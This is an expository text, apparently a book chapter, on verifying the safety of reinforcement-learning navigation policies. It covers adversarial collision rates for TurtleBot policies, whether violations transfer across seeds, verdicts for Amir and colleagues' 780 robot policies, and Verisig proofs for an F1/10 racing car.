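Jumping World was a poor test of whether failures transfer, because even near a violation its policies collided only about 2% of the time. Corsi and colleagues got a much stronger signal from a wheeled robot. They trained five policies to drive it, used ProVe to find each policy's violating inputs, and then started four of the policies near the fifth's violations.

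### Fifteen distances and a target

The robot is a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small research platform. It has to reach a target in an arena full of obstacles without a map, a task known as mapless navigation. A laser scanner (lidar) measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 15 beams, spaced about 13° apart. Each reading runs from 0, when the robot is touching the obstacle, to 1, when the beam detects nothing. Two more inputs give the direction and distance of the target. The network has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each, with 5,442 weights and biases in total. It outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for forward speed and one for turning.

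The reward is 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. At every other step, it is three times the distance the robot has moved closer to the target, minus 0.001. Corsi and colleagues found it hard to get a success rate above 90% on this task. Their task description sets a cutoff of 95% success, but for the experiments below they accepted any policy with at least 94% success and at most 3% collisions. Two of the five PPO policies have a 94% success rate. So these policies, unlike those in the grid, already had some accidents in ordinary testing.

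As in the grid, the cutoff is meant to rule out poor training as the cause of the violations. *ROVER* (2025) verifies a similar robot, which has 24 lidar points, without looking at the network's weights. It starts from a policy that has had only 500 episodes of training and behaves in visibly unsafe ways. A violation is to be expected from such a policy, but is more surprising in one that reaches the target 98% of the time.

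In Jumping World, a single rule excluded every collision. Corsi and colleagues don't attempt such a rule for the robot. They use a limited set of properties from two earlier studies. The 2021 ProVe paper by Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli had three rules for a TurtleBot3: go straight if the target is ahead and the scanner detects no obstacle, never turn left if an obstacle is close on the left, and never turn right if one is close on the right. The rules in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, by Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), forbid driving forward into an obstacle that is straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right.

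Amir and colleagues give the exact numbers for their rules. Their robot had seven beams, 30° apart, with a range of one metre, and it could only move forward by 5 cm or turn on the spot by 30°. For an obstacle straight ahead, the input condition P was:

- the middle beam reads between 0.135 and 0.185 m;
- each of the other six beams reads anything from 0.2 to 1 m;
- the target lies in any direction, at a scaled distance of 0.2 to 1.

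The output condition Q was that "forward" gets the highest score. The scanner sits in the middle of the robot, so no obstacle can be closer to it than 0.135 m, and 0.185 m is that distance plus one forward step. A policy that drives forward here collides within two steps, even though it has room to turn. The newer robot's policy outputs a speed and a turning rate instead of scores, so Q has to put a limit on one of those numbers.

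If the list of rules is incomplete, an Adversarial Rate of 0% would prove only that the policy obeys the listed rules, and the robot could still collide. Neighbouring beams are 13° apart, which leaves a gap of about 11 cm at half a metre. A chair leg can stand in that gap, and no rule about the readings covers an obstacle that every beam misses. The robot may also approach too fast to stop, as network A did with long moves. Some violations, however, may be harmless. If the list includes the rule about going straight, a policy that swerves on an empty floor breaks it without hitting anything.

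### Sampling around a violation

The adversarial collision rate comes from a procedure that combines the verifier with the simulator:

1. Run the trained policy from ordinary starts and record how often it collides.
2. Run ProVe on the safety properties. If it proves them all, the Adversarial Rate is zero and there is nothing to sample.
3. Otherwise, take the violating inputs that ProVe returns and sample states close to them. These states make up the near-violation region.
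4. Start the robot in each sampled state, let the policy drive, and record the share of runs that end in a collision.

The third step is more complicated for the robot than for Jumping World, where an input translates directly into a position on the grid. A violating input for the robot is a list of 15 distances plus a target, but the simulator needs a whole scene, with obstacles placed so that the beams return roughly those distances.

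These are the results for the five PPO policies, which differ in their seed. All figures are percentages.

| Seed | Success | Collisions, ordinary starts | Adversarial Rate | Collisions, starts near violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 ± 0.7 | 2 ± 1.1 | 1.4 | 23 ± 4.3 |
| 1 | 94 ± 1.2 | 1 ± 0.7 | 1.9 | 17 ± 2.5 |
| 2 | 94 ± 0.7 | 2 ± 1.3 | 2.8 | 21 ± 3.4 |
| 3 | 98 ± 0.4 | 1 ± 0.4 | 2.1 | 20 ± 3.5 |
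| 4 | 95 ± 1.1 | 1 ± 0.9 | 0.8 | 19 ± 2.4 |

The policies collided in 1.4% of runs from ordinary starts, on average, and in 20% of runs from starts near their violations, about 14 times as often. The ordinary rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the factor could be anywhere from about 11 to 22.

The Adversarial Rates are also much higher than in the grid, where they stayed below 0.1%. The two tasks have different inputs and rules, so the 25-fold difference doesn't measure how much worse the robot's policies are. Rates of one or two percent have been found elsewhere. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimated violation rates for navigation policies with memory, which carry information from one step to the next. The average was about 1% in a 4-by-4 grid, about 13% in an 8-by-8 grid, and below 1% in a 16-by-16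 grid, so the rate did not consistently rise with grid size.

### Why most of these runs end safely

About four in five runs that start in the near-violation region end without a collision, even though Corsi and colleagues chose these starts to make the policy fail. This is partly because the region contains many safe inputs. It includes every input within some distance of a violating one, and the policy may respond sensibly to most of them.

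The adversarial collision rate for the same network can vary widely with that distance. For network B, the toy vehicle with the spike, and moves of 0.05, the rate is 49% when starts are drawn evenly from the violating inputs alone, 27% when they are drawn from everything within 0.005 of a violating input, and 12% when they are drawn from everything within 0.02.

With 17 inputs, the dilution can be far stronger. Suppose the violating inputs fill a box that is equally wide in every direction, and someone samples evenly from that box plus a margin of a tenth of its width on each side. The enlarged box is 1.2 times as wide in each of the 17 directions, so it has about 22 times the volume, and only about one sample in 22 would be a violating input.

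Corsi and colleagues don't report the distance they used, the number of starts, or what the ± figures measure. The 20% can therefore be compared with the 1.4% from the same policies, but not with an adversarial collision rate from another task or paper.

A run can also begin with a violation and still end well if the robot takes one bad turn at low speed and steers away at the next step.

### The same test with another training algorithm

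PPO might have some weakness of its own, so Corsi and colleagues repeated the experiment with TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). TD3 trains separate networks to estimate how much reward an action will bring, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates. They chose it over the better-known DQN because it can output continuous speeds. The results for four new policies, again in percent, were:

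| Seed | Success | Collisions, ordinary starts | Adversarial Rate | Collisions, starts near violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 ± 1.0 | 2 ± 1.5 | 6.5 | 34 ± 2.4 |
| 1 | 96 ± 1.7 | 1 ± 0.4 | 1.0 | 12 ± 1.3 |
| 2 | 95 ± 1.5 | 1 ± 0.3 | 2.1 | 19 ± 2.1 |
| 3 | 98 ± 0.7 | 1 ± 0.6 | 4.5 | 26 ± 2.2 |

Collision rates range from 12% to 34% for starts near violations, compared with 1% to 2% for ordinary starts, so the effect does not depend on PPO. Corsi and colleagues suggest that adversarial inputs are independent of the training algorithm, but two algorithms on one robot are weak evidence for that. The TD3 policies succeed slightly more often than the PPO policies, yet their Adversarial Rates average 3.5%, nearly double the PPO average of 1.8%. With so few policies, this difference may be chance, but it gives little reason to think the algorithm has no effect on the amount of unsafe input.

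The two TD3 policies with the highest success rate, 98%, also have by far the highest Adversarial Rates. A developer choosing by success rate would therefore have picked one of these two, and would have had little warning from their ordinary collision rates of 2% and 1%.

In the TD3 group, the Adversarial Rate and the collision rate near violations rise together, from 1.0% and 12% to 6.5% and 34%. This would be expected if the sampling distance is fixed, because a larger violating region takes up more of the space within that distance of a violation. The PPO group shows no such pattern. The policy with the lowest Adversarial Rate, 0.8%, collided near its violations almost as often as the one with the highest, 2.8%. But the PPO policies span a narrower range of Adversarial Rates, and their collision rates differ by little more than the ± figures, so a weak relation could easily be hidden.

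### A rate that depends on the start

The 20% figure is the chance of a collision when the robot starts near a violation that ProVe has found. Estimating the robot's overall chance of an accident also requires knowing how often it gets into such a state.

Suppose a share q of ordinary runs enters the near-violation region, and that entering it mid-run is as dangerous as starting there. Then 0.2 · q of all runs enter the region and collide. The ordinary collision rate of 1.4% already includes these runs, so q can be at most 1.4/20, or 7%. If q is 1%, the region accounts for 0.2 of the 1.4 percentage points, or one collision in seven, and the rest have some other cause. The experiment doesn't measure q, so it can't show what share of ordinary collisions the region accounts for.

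The Adversarial Rate is not a forecast either, as Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) warned when they introduced it in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*. In the grid, it at least stayed above the collision rate from ordinary starts. But for seed 0 of the PPO group, the Adversarial Rate is 1.4%, which is lower than the 2% of ordinary runs in which the robot collided.

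The 20% still matters because q depends on the arena and how people use the robot, and both can change after testing. A warehouse may rearrange its shelves, or staff may switch the robot on wherever they last left it, perhaps with its front against a wall. If the new conditions put the robot in the near-violation region more often, accidents rise even though the network has not changed since it passed the tests.

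### Seed 0's violations and the other four policies

To find out whether the policies share their violations, Corsi and colleagues sampled starts near the violating inputs of the PPO policy from seed 0 and ran the other four PPO policies from those starts. They call this an ablation study and chose the robot for it because its high collision rates make differences between policies easier to see. The table lists the resulting rates beside the two earlier rates for each policy, in percent.

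| Seed | Ordinary starts | Near its own violations | Near seed 0's violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ± 0.7 | 17 ± 2.5 | 2 ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 ± 1.3 | 21 ± 3.4 | 2 ± 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 ± 0.4 | 20 ± 3.5 | 3 ± 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 ± 0.9 | 19 ± 2.4 | 1 ± 0.7 |

The four other policies collided in 1% to 3% of runs started near seed 0's violations, while seed 0 had collided in 23% of runs from that region. Most of the danger in those starts evidently came from seed 0's weights.

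Difficult starting positions alone can't account for collision rates of 17% to 23%, unless seed 0's violations happen to lie in unusually easy places. This matters for the earlier tables because most of the properties concern inputs with an obstacle close to the robot, so starts near a violation tend to be in tight spots, where any policy might crash more often. But the starts near seed 0's violations are in tight spots for every policy, and four of the five policies avoided a collision nearly every time.

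Corsi and colleagues write that the collision rate "does not increase" in this test. That is right for seeds 2 and 4. The rate for seed 1 rises from 1% to 2%, which is within the ± figures and could be mostly rounding. The statement doesn't fit seed 3, whose rate rises from 1 ± 0.4% to 3 ± 0.2%, because those ranges don't overlap. Averaged over the four policies, collisions rise from 1.25% to 2%.

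The strength of the evidence from seed 3 depends on the number of starts, which the paper does not report. If the true collision rate were still 1%, a test of 100 starts would produce three or more collisions about 8% of the time, and the chance of this happening to at least one of the four policies tested would be more than one in four. With 200 starts, six or more collisions would occur less than 2% of the time. With 1,000 starts, thirty collisions would practically rule out chance. The small ± 0.2 suggests a large test, but the ± 4.3 and ± 3.5 elsewhere, if they are standard deviations between batches, look more like the result of batches of one or two hundred runs.

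If the rise is real, it could have two causes. Seed 3 may share some of seed 0's violations, or it may collide slightly more often whenever an obstacle is close. The experiment can't separate these because it has no control group, such as starts with an obstacle equally close but no known violation nearby. If shared violations explain the whole rise, the size of the overlap can be calculated from three collision rates. Seed 3 collides in 20% of runs near its own violations, 1% from ordinary starts and 3% near seed 0's violations, so about a tenth of the starts near seed 0's violations, (3 − 1)/(20 − 1), would be as dangerous for seed 3 as those near its own. The same calculation with the averages for all four policies gives about 4%.

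So the test rules out that these policies fail in mostly the same places, but it does not rule out a small overlap. Some overlap would be unsurprising, since even two unrelated violating regions that each fill about 2% of the checked set will usually overlap somewhere.

### How far four comparisons reach

Corsi and colleagues report results for four of the twenty possible source-target pairs among the five policies, all with seed 0 as the source. They give no cross-seed figures for TD3 or Jumping World. All five policies have the same network design and training settings. The tables don't show whether a violation of a PPO policy affects a TD3 policy more or less than it affects another PPO policy.

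The missing pairs matter because violations can transfer mainly in one direction. For example, a very bad toy network might drive on at every distance from 0 to 0.1. Every input that causes a violation in network B also causes one in this network, but only 12.5% of the bad network's violating inputs cause violations in B. Testing only B's violations would therefore show complete transfer, while testing only the bad network's would show little. Seed 0 has the second-lowest Adversarial Rate of the five robot policies, so its violations are a fairly small sample for judging the others.

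The unreported sampling distance weakens the test less than it might seem to, because seed 0 would not have collided in 23% of runs from its own region if the starts had been spread over most of the input set. But collision rate is an imprecise measure of shared violations, since a policy may give the unsafe output at a start and still recover, or give a safe one and crash later. A more direct test would have been to feed seed 0's violating inputs into the other four networks and report how many of them break the same rule there.

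*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from the Quebec AI institute Mila, reports that attacks can transfer even between environments, so the robot result does not establish that failures generally stay with one network.

### No proof to carry over

Corsi and colleagues present the cross-seed test as evidence that analysing one model can't establish the safety of others. A proof covers only the model it was made for, so that conclusion holds without the test, which only checks whether failures transfer. To test whether a safety result transfers, one would take a policy proven to satisfy the properties and run the verifier on policies trained with other seeds.

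All nine robot policies in the two main tables have an Adversarial Rate above zero, so each violates at least one of the listed properties. The PPO policies fail in different places, as networks B and C do. Someone who tested seed 3 only near seed 0's violations would have measured a collision rate of 3% and missed the region where it is 20%.

The comparison missing here requires a larger pool of policies, in which a property holds for some and fails for others. Amir and colleagues had such a pool, with 780 policies for their simpler robot.

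## 780 robot policies: the same property, different verdicts

Amir and colleagues trained their 780 policies in 2022 and published the results in 2023. They used three algorithms: PPO, DDQN and Reinforce. DDQN is a refinement of DQN that estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest value. Reinforce, a much older method, makes the actions of successful runs more likely. They ran each algorithm with 52 seeds and kept five snapshots from each run, which gave 260 policies per algorithm.

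The policies looked equally good in training, where each had a success rate of at least 96%. They also had the same small architecture, with nine inputs (seven lidar distances plus the direction and distance of the target), two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs, and an output score for each of the three moves (forward, left and right). Each network had 483 weights and biases, about a third as many as the smallest Jumping World network.

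### Encoding collisions and loops

Three of the six properties forbid this robot from driving forward into a nearby obstacle. Each is a single-step check because it depends on only one evaluation of the network.

The output condition requires the score for "forward" to beat the other scores by a margin before the verifier counts a violation. This keeps near-ties from counting as violations, but it weakens the proofs, because a policy that passes might still choose "forward" by less than that margin.

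The other three properties concern loops, in which the robot turns on the spot forever and never reaches the target. In the alternating loop, it turns left and then right, which brings it back to where it began. It then gets the same input and, because the policy has no memory, makes the same two turns again. In the left and right cycles, it makes twelve 30° turns in one direction, which add up to a full circle.

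To check a loop, the verifier has to follow the policy over several decisions. Amir and colleagues chained copies of the network together, one for each step, and linked their inputs with a sliding window. Each turn is as wide as the gap between two beams, so after a turn, six of the seven readings are old ones shifted by one place, and only the reading at the edge is new. The target's distance stays the same and its direction changes by 30°. A full circle therefore has 14 unknowns (twelve beam readings plus the target's distance and direction), instead of the 108 that twelve unrelated inputs would have.

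This is a small piece of closed-loop verification. It works without a map because turning on the spot changes the readings predictably, whereas the readings after driving forward depend on where the obstacles are.

### The verdicts

| Algorithm | Policies | Violated at least one collision property | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 0 |
| Reinforce | 260 | 256 | 4 |
| PPO | 260 | 236 | 24 |
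| Total | 780 | 752 | 28 |

When the loop properties are counted, 778 of the 780 policies violated at least one property, including 26 of the 28 that had passed the collision checks. The two that passed everything were both PPO policies.

About 9.6% of the checks ran out of time. A twelve-step check involves 384 ReLUs, compared with 32 for a collision check, so the verifier has far more cases to consider. The timeouts can't reduce the counts of 752 and 778, because the verifier found at least one violation for each of those policies.

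The counts don't measure how much of the input set is unsafe. A policy that violates the property in one tiny region gets the same verdict as one that drives into half of all obstacles.

### What one proof says about the next policy

Suppose a developer verifies one PPO policy and it passes all three collision checks. Of the other 259 PPO policies, 23 also pass, so one drawn at random from them has a 23/259 chance of passing, or about 9%. That is nearly the same as the 24/260 chance for a policy drawn from the whole group, as random drawing guarantees for any pool. A developer who assumed the first proof covered the second policy would be wrong about 91% of the time. For Reinforce, the corresponding chance of passing is 3/259, or about 1%.

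The five snapshots from one run share most of their history, so the 260 policies are not independent tries. The 24 that pass could come from 24 different seeds, or from as few as five. Either way, a second policy from a different seed has a 7.5% to 9% chance of passing. But the grouping does affect how well that figure would predict new training runs. With 95% confidence, 24 passes in 260 independent tries would put the true rate between roughly 6% and 13%, while five passes in 52 tries would put it between roughly 3% and 21%.

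Passing policies probably cluster by seed. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021) reports violation rates for the best snapshots of three seeds, all with similar returns. On one property, the average rate was 9.3% for the first seed and 5.3% for the second, while all of the third seed's best snapshots had a rate of zero.

The verdicts show whether a result for one policy holds for another, but not whether the policies fail on the same inputs, which the cross-seed test on the newer robot examined. Amir and colleagues have published their code and models, so anyone could test each policy's counterexamples on the other 779.

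### Properties lost with more training

Snapshots of the same run can also get different verdicts. Amir and colleagues counted the runs in which a property held for one snapshot and failed for a later one, but only for the left and right cycles. This happened in 21 of the 52 DDQN runs, 10 of the Reinforce runs and 1 of the PPO runs, although the success rate stayed at 96% or more throughout.

Research on a related algorithm suggests why DDQN did worst. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the preferred action changes while DQN-type agents learn to play Atari games. A single update changed it in about 10% of states, and the figure was still around 5% late in training, when performance had levelled off. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, and half guessed 1,000 or more.

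These agents pick the action with the highest estimated value, so when two values are close, a slight change in the weights can change which action they pick. Schaul and colleagues found less churn when they used a training method that pushes the values further apart, and much less when they replaced the deep network with a linear one. They measured churn on states from the agent's stored experience. No data constrain the network in states the agent has never visited, so churn may be even greater there.

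PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, which may explain why it lost only one property. But the comparison covers only one robot and two properties, and the grid world's unsafe region moved a long way in 60 PPO updates.

### Choosing a policy with a verifier

Amir and colleagues wanted to use the verdicts for model selection, which means training many policies, verifying all of them and keeping the ones that pass. They also used the verifier to find overly cautious policies, so that a user could instead choose a policy that takes shorter paths to the target.

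If each new seed had a 9.2% chance of producing a PPO policy that passes the collision checks, a developer would have to train about 31 policies for a 95% chance of getting at least one that passes. At Reinforce's rate of 1.5%, the developer would have to train about 193. For DDQN, the pool contains no evidence that more training runs would ever produce one.

When the safety requirement is stricter, it's possible that none of the trained policies will meet it. For *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 PPO policies on each of two navigation tasks, changing only the seed. They found none that was safe over the whole input domain. In the simpler task, a particle moves around obstacles in two dimensions. The five best policies on that task had no collisions in 100 trials each, yet the verifier returned SAT for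 all five.

In a later comparison, the same five policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. If these rates are per episode, the worst of the five would complete 100 episodes without a collision more than half the time.

When every candidate fails, Corsi and colleagues add a shield. It prevented all collisions but made each decision 31 to 40 times slower, though it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. To reduce this delay, they run the shield only where the policy might be unsafe. ε-ProVe first divides the input set into boxes that look safe or unsafe. Marabou, an exact verifier, then checks the boxes that look safe, and any box with a counterexample joins the unsafe list. This removes ε-ProVe's small error, which would otherwise leave some unsafe inputs unshielded.

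A developer without a shield could still rank the failing policies by violation rate. Corsi and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as a way to pick the best of several models that standard measures did not distinguish.

### Selection without a safety property

All these methods need someone to write down the property first. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to select policies without a written property. The method assumes that good policies tend to agree with each other, while bad ones make different mistakes.

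The disagreement between two networks N₁ and N₂ on a chosen set of inputs is the smallest α such that |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ α for every x in the set. To find it, the method joins the networks so that both receive the same input, and a verifier checks whether any input in the set makes their outputs differ by at least a trial value. If such an input exists (SAT), the method tries a larger value, and if none exists (UNSAT), a smaller one. Each network's score is its average disagreement with the others. The method discards the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats.

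They tried this on three control tasks. For each task, they used 16 policies that were trained from different seeds and all did well in training. Then they changed the conditions. For example, the cart in CartPole got a much longer track, and Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the Internet, started with a sending rate of up to eight times its link's capacity.

| Task | Policies that coped with the new conditions | Policies selected | Bad policies among those selected | Chance of doing this well by random choice |
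|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5 of 16 | 3 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 12 of 16 | 5 | 0 | 18% |
| Aurora | 7 of 16 | 3 | 0 | 6% |

This is good evidence that agreement can separate policies with equal rewards, but the method works only if the good policies are the ones that agree. The toy networks A, B and C each differ from the other two by up to 0.4, so the method would give all three the same score, although only A is safe. In a pool like the DDQN policies, where every member violates a collision property, even the networks that agree best would be unsafe. A policy preferred for its agreement therefore still needs a proof of the safety property.

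### Searching with gradients instead

Verifiers are slow, so Amir and colleagues tried a quicker search to see whether it would give the same verdicts. They used a gradient attack called the basic iterative method, which starts in the centre of the allowed input ranges and calculates which small change to each input would bring the network closer to the unsafe output. It makes those changes, staying within the ranges, and repeats the process for 40 steps.

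The attack found 1,421 of the 2,126 violations that the verifier had found, or about two thirds. A developer relying on the attack alone would have recorded the other 705 as passes.

Gradient attacks miss violations because they only follow the local slope. If network B's spike were at 0.03, an attack starting at 0.05, the centre of the range, would climb towards 0.1, away from the spike, and find no violation. Starting from several points would help, but Amir and colleagues used only one, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient attacks.

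Amir and colleagues also tested gradient attacks in place of the verifier. For one set of Aurora policies, a single gradient step found the same disagreement as the verifier for 70 of the 120 pairs, and a stronger attack with many steps did so for 104. Even with the stronger attack, a bad Aurora policy survived selection under one of three rules for discarding policies, and on CartPole and Mountain Car the attacks let bad policies through under all three.

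It makes sense to run the attack first, since any violation it finds is real and disproves the property, and then to use the verifier on the policies where the attack finds none. Verifiers have also become faster. In the July 2026 comparison by Marzari and colleagues, tools that bound a network's output scaled better on reinforcement-learning policies than exact solvers did. Checks over several steps, like the loop properties, still have no standard benchmark.

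### Why equal success leaves room for different verdicts

Equal success, like equal reward, constrains what policies do only in the states they visit. Many settings of the 483 weights and biases fit those states equally well, and the seed helps determine which one training produces.

The collision properties test a region where training data are likely to be scarce. For an obstacle straight ahead, the middle beam's reading must fall in a band only as wide as one forward step. A policy that has learned to keep its distance seldom enters that band, so it gets few examples from it. The loops should also be rare in training, because a policy that often got stuck would not reach the target 96% of the time.

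*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already described the general problem for supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. Image classifiers trained identically except for the random seed did equally well on ordinary test images but very differently on corrupted ones. "Underspecification" means that the training task does not determine which of these networks you get.

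In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects which states a policy visits, and so which data it learns from. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) demonstrated this with simulated walking robots. One trained policy controlled the robot for part of a successful run, and then another took over. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, PPO policies failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests, but in 81.6% of tests where they took over from PPO policies trained with other seeds.

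The starting states were recoverable, since the policy that had produced them could nearly always continue from them. But a plot of the states visited by six policies showed almost no overlap, even between policies trained by the same algorithm. Each policy kept the robot upright in its own posture and often could not recover from another policy's. On Ant, a four-legged robot that rarely falls over, only about 3.5% of handovers between PPO policies ended in failure. So these differences cause fewer failures when the task tolerates more error.

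Policies can differ even when trained on the same data, as Gross and colleagues found in December 2025 with their taxi policies. They were studying the Rashomon effect, in which several models give identical predictions but rely on their inputs in different ways. To apply this idea to sequential decisions, they required policies to visit the same states and take the same actions with the same probabilities. This requirement is much stricter than requiring equal success, and the 780 robot policies did not have to meet it.

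Gross and colleagues then ranked the inputs by how strongly each affected the network's output. In some of the 82 identically behaving policies, remaining fuel ranked second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while in others the order was reversed. When the number of jobs rose from five to ten, none of the five policies they tested could finish, but at every step at least one of them proposed an action that kept success possible. They used a model checker to prove that a policy choosing correctly among the five policies' proposed actions would complete all ten jobs with probability 1.

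The experiment doesn't show that the different rankings caused the different failures. Gross and colleagues tested only policies whose rankings differed, so there was no comparison group of policies with the same ranking but different weights.

### Readings that may never occur

The verifier considers every combination of readings within the bounds, including some that the robot may never receive. A policy might therefore fail verification because of readings that would never occur in practice.

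This can be a serious problem for other kinds of network. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that when a verifier can search all possible images, its counterexamples for a digit classifier are often random noise. Limiting the search to inputs that resemble the training data gave more meaningful counterexamples. Similarly, for policies with memory, a verifier may report a counterexample that relies on an internal state no sequence of observations could produce. Marzari and colleagues list such spurious counterexamples among the field's open problems.

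Amir and colleagues reply that a robot without a map can meet "any possible sensor reading". The geometry mostly supports this claim. Seven thin posts, one in the path of each beam, can produce any combination of distances that the collision properties allow, and the target can be anywhere. Ordinary objects can also produce allowed readings. When an obstacle is 0.15 m straight ahead, the neighbouring beams must read at least 0.2 m, as they would with a chair leg or a pillar 20 cm thick. A flat wall facing the robot fits the properties only if it is between about 0.173 and 0.185 m away, because the neighbouring beams would hit a closer wall at less than 0.2 m.

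The readings are possible, but some may be very rare in a real building. Restricting the search to familiar inputs, as with the digit images, would be risky here because it would exclude states that a policy hardly ever visited in training, where its violations are most likely to have gone unnoticed.

The loop properties also assume that every turn is exactly 30° and that the readings repeat perfectly. On a real floor, wheel slip and sensor noise could eventually break a loop that is endless in the formula.

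Amir and colleagues therefore also ran policies on the physical robot, and report that the ones the verifier had flagged were flawed. They describe these trials only briefly, with a video. The trials are evidence that such failures can happen on a real robot, but they don't show how many of the 778 failing policies would ever hit anything.

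## A racing car: proving safety over a whole set of starting positions

The checks on the 780 policies covered one decision, or a few turns on the spot. A proof that a moving robot will not hit anything has to cover the whole run, from every position where the run may begin. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, proved this for a small racing car, then drove the real car down a hallway to test how well the proofs held in practice.

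### Seven seconds in a hallway

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale racing car. In the study, it drives through hallways with right-angle bends, at constant throttle and a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. Ten times a second, the policy receives a lidar scan and outputs a steering angle between −15° and 15°. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but these policies use only 21, 41 or 61 of them.

The car may start anywhere in a 20 cm range across the middle of the hallway. It then drives for 7 seconds, which takes it around the first bend and about halfway down the next hallway. The safety property is that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall. If a verifier proves this, the 20 cm range contains no adversarial starting state for that policy, at least in the model. The proof doesn't cover starts outside the range or anything that happens after 7 seconds.

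### Following every start at once

Testing follows one start at a time. Verisig, the tool in the study, follows a whole range of starts together, and repeats these calculations for each tenth of a second:

1. From the possible positions and headings of the car, work out the possible length of each lidar ray.
2. From those lengths, work out the steering angles that the network could output.
3. From those angles, work out where the car could be a tenth of a second later.
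4. Check that none of these positions is within 0.3 m of a wall.

The third step uses a "bicycle model", which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel. The car's heading changes at a rate of v · tan(δ) / 0.45, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and 0.45 m the distance between the wheels. At top speed and full steering, the car turns at about 82° per second.

For the second step, *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) describes the network with the same kind of equations as the car's motion. These networks use tanh instead of ReLU. If z is a neuron's input, the function g(t) = tanh(t · z) starts at 0, changes at a rate of z · (1 − g²) and reaches the neuron's output, tanh(z), at t = 1. Verisig can therefore use Flow*, a program built to track physical motion, to track both the car and, layer by layer, the network.

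Flow* can't compute the reachable positions exactly. It represents each quantity as a polynomial plus an error interval wide enough to contain the true value, which makes the computed set somewhat too large. Each step starts from the set computed in the previous one, so the excess can grow over the 70 steps of a run.

A lot of this excess comes from the lidar model. A ray's length is the distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the shortest line to the wall. With the wall 1 m away, an uncertainty of 1° either way in the car's heading changes the length of a head-on ray by less than a millimetre, but a ray at 75° could be anywhere from 3.63 to 4.13 m long. Near a bend, a ray may hit either of two walls, so Verisig has to follow both possibilities separately.

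A smaller range of starting positions leaves less uncertainty at every step, so Ivanov and colleagues cut the 20 cm range into 40 pieces of 0.5 cm and verified each one separately. If that failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 cm, then 0.1 cm. The property holds for the whole range only if it holds for every piece.

A later experiment with the same car model shows how much a result can depend on this excess. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, verified a car with a fixed steering rule, and merged similar possibilities to save time. When they kept at most 25 possibilities per step, they could guarantee a distance of 9 cm from the walls, after 49 hours of computing. With 100, they could guarantee 21 cm, after 109 hours. The car and its steering were the same in both cases. (The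 guarantee holds with 95% confidence, because they estimated the errors in the car's perception from data.)

### Three trainings of each design

Ivanov and colleagues used two training algorithms, TD3 and its predecessor DDPG. TD3 estimates future reward with two networks instead of DDPG's one. Each policy had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. For policies with 21 rays, they trained each combination of algorithm and layer size three times, for a total of 12 policies.

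| Algorithm and layer size | Training | Result | Width of each piece | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 1 | proved | 0.2 cm | 4,126 s |
| DDPG, 64 | 2 | proved | 0.2 cm | 4,122 s |
| DDPG, 64 | 3 | did not finish | – | – |
| DDPG, 128 | 1, 2 and 3 | did not finish | – | – |
| TD3, 64 | 1 | proved | 0.5 cm | 4,731 s |
| TD3, 64 | 2 | proved | 0.5 cm | 8,094 s |
| TD3, 64 | 3 | proved | 0.5 cm | 8,641 s |
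| TD3, 128 | 1 | proved | 0.5 cm | 3,760 s |
| TD3, 128 | 2 | proved | 0.5 cm | 5,954 s |
| TD3, 128 | 3 | tool crashed | – | – |

All three trainings gave the same result for two of the four designs. All the small TD3 policies have a proof, and none of the large DDPG policies does. Two of the small DDPG policies have proofs, but Ivanov and colleagues stopped the third attempt after 10 hours on the narrowest pieces. Two of the large TD3 policies also have proofs, but the software crashed during the third attempt, which provides little information about the policy.

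The times are per piece, so a whole proof takes much longer. The first small DDPG policy needed 100 pieces, or about 115 hours of computing, and the first small TD3 policy needed 40 pieces, or about 53 hours. The machine had 80 cores and could work on many pieces at once. About a tenth of the computing time went on the network, and the rest on the car and the lidar. The fastest proof was for a large network, with 128 neurons per layer. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a large network with smooth responses can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

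More rays were a bigger obstacle. Ivanov and colleagues trained four more TD3 policies, one of each size with 41 rays and one of each size with 61. Three of the verification attempts did not finish. For the small policy with 41 rays, Verisig proved 98 of the 100 pieces, and the researchers stopped the other two after 24 hours. They count this as a success, but 4 mm of the 20 cm range has no proof.

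### Unproved policies may still be safe

None of these results shows that a policy is unsafe. An unfinished check of the racing car doesn't produce an input on which the policy does the wrong thing, as a failed check did for the 780 policies. The policy may hit a wall from some starting position, or the computed set may be too large.

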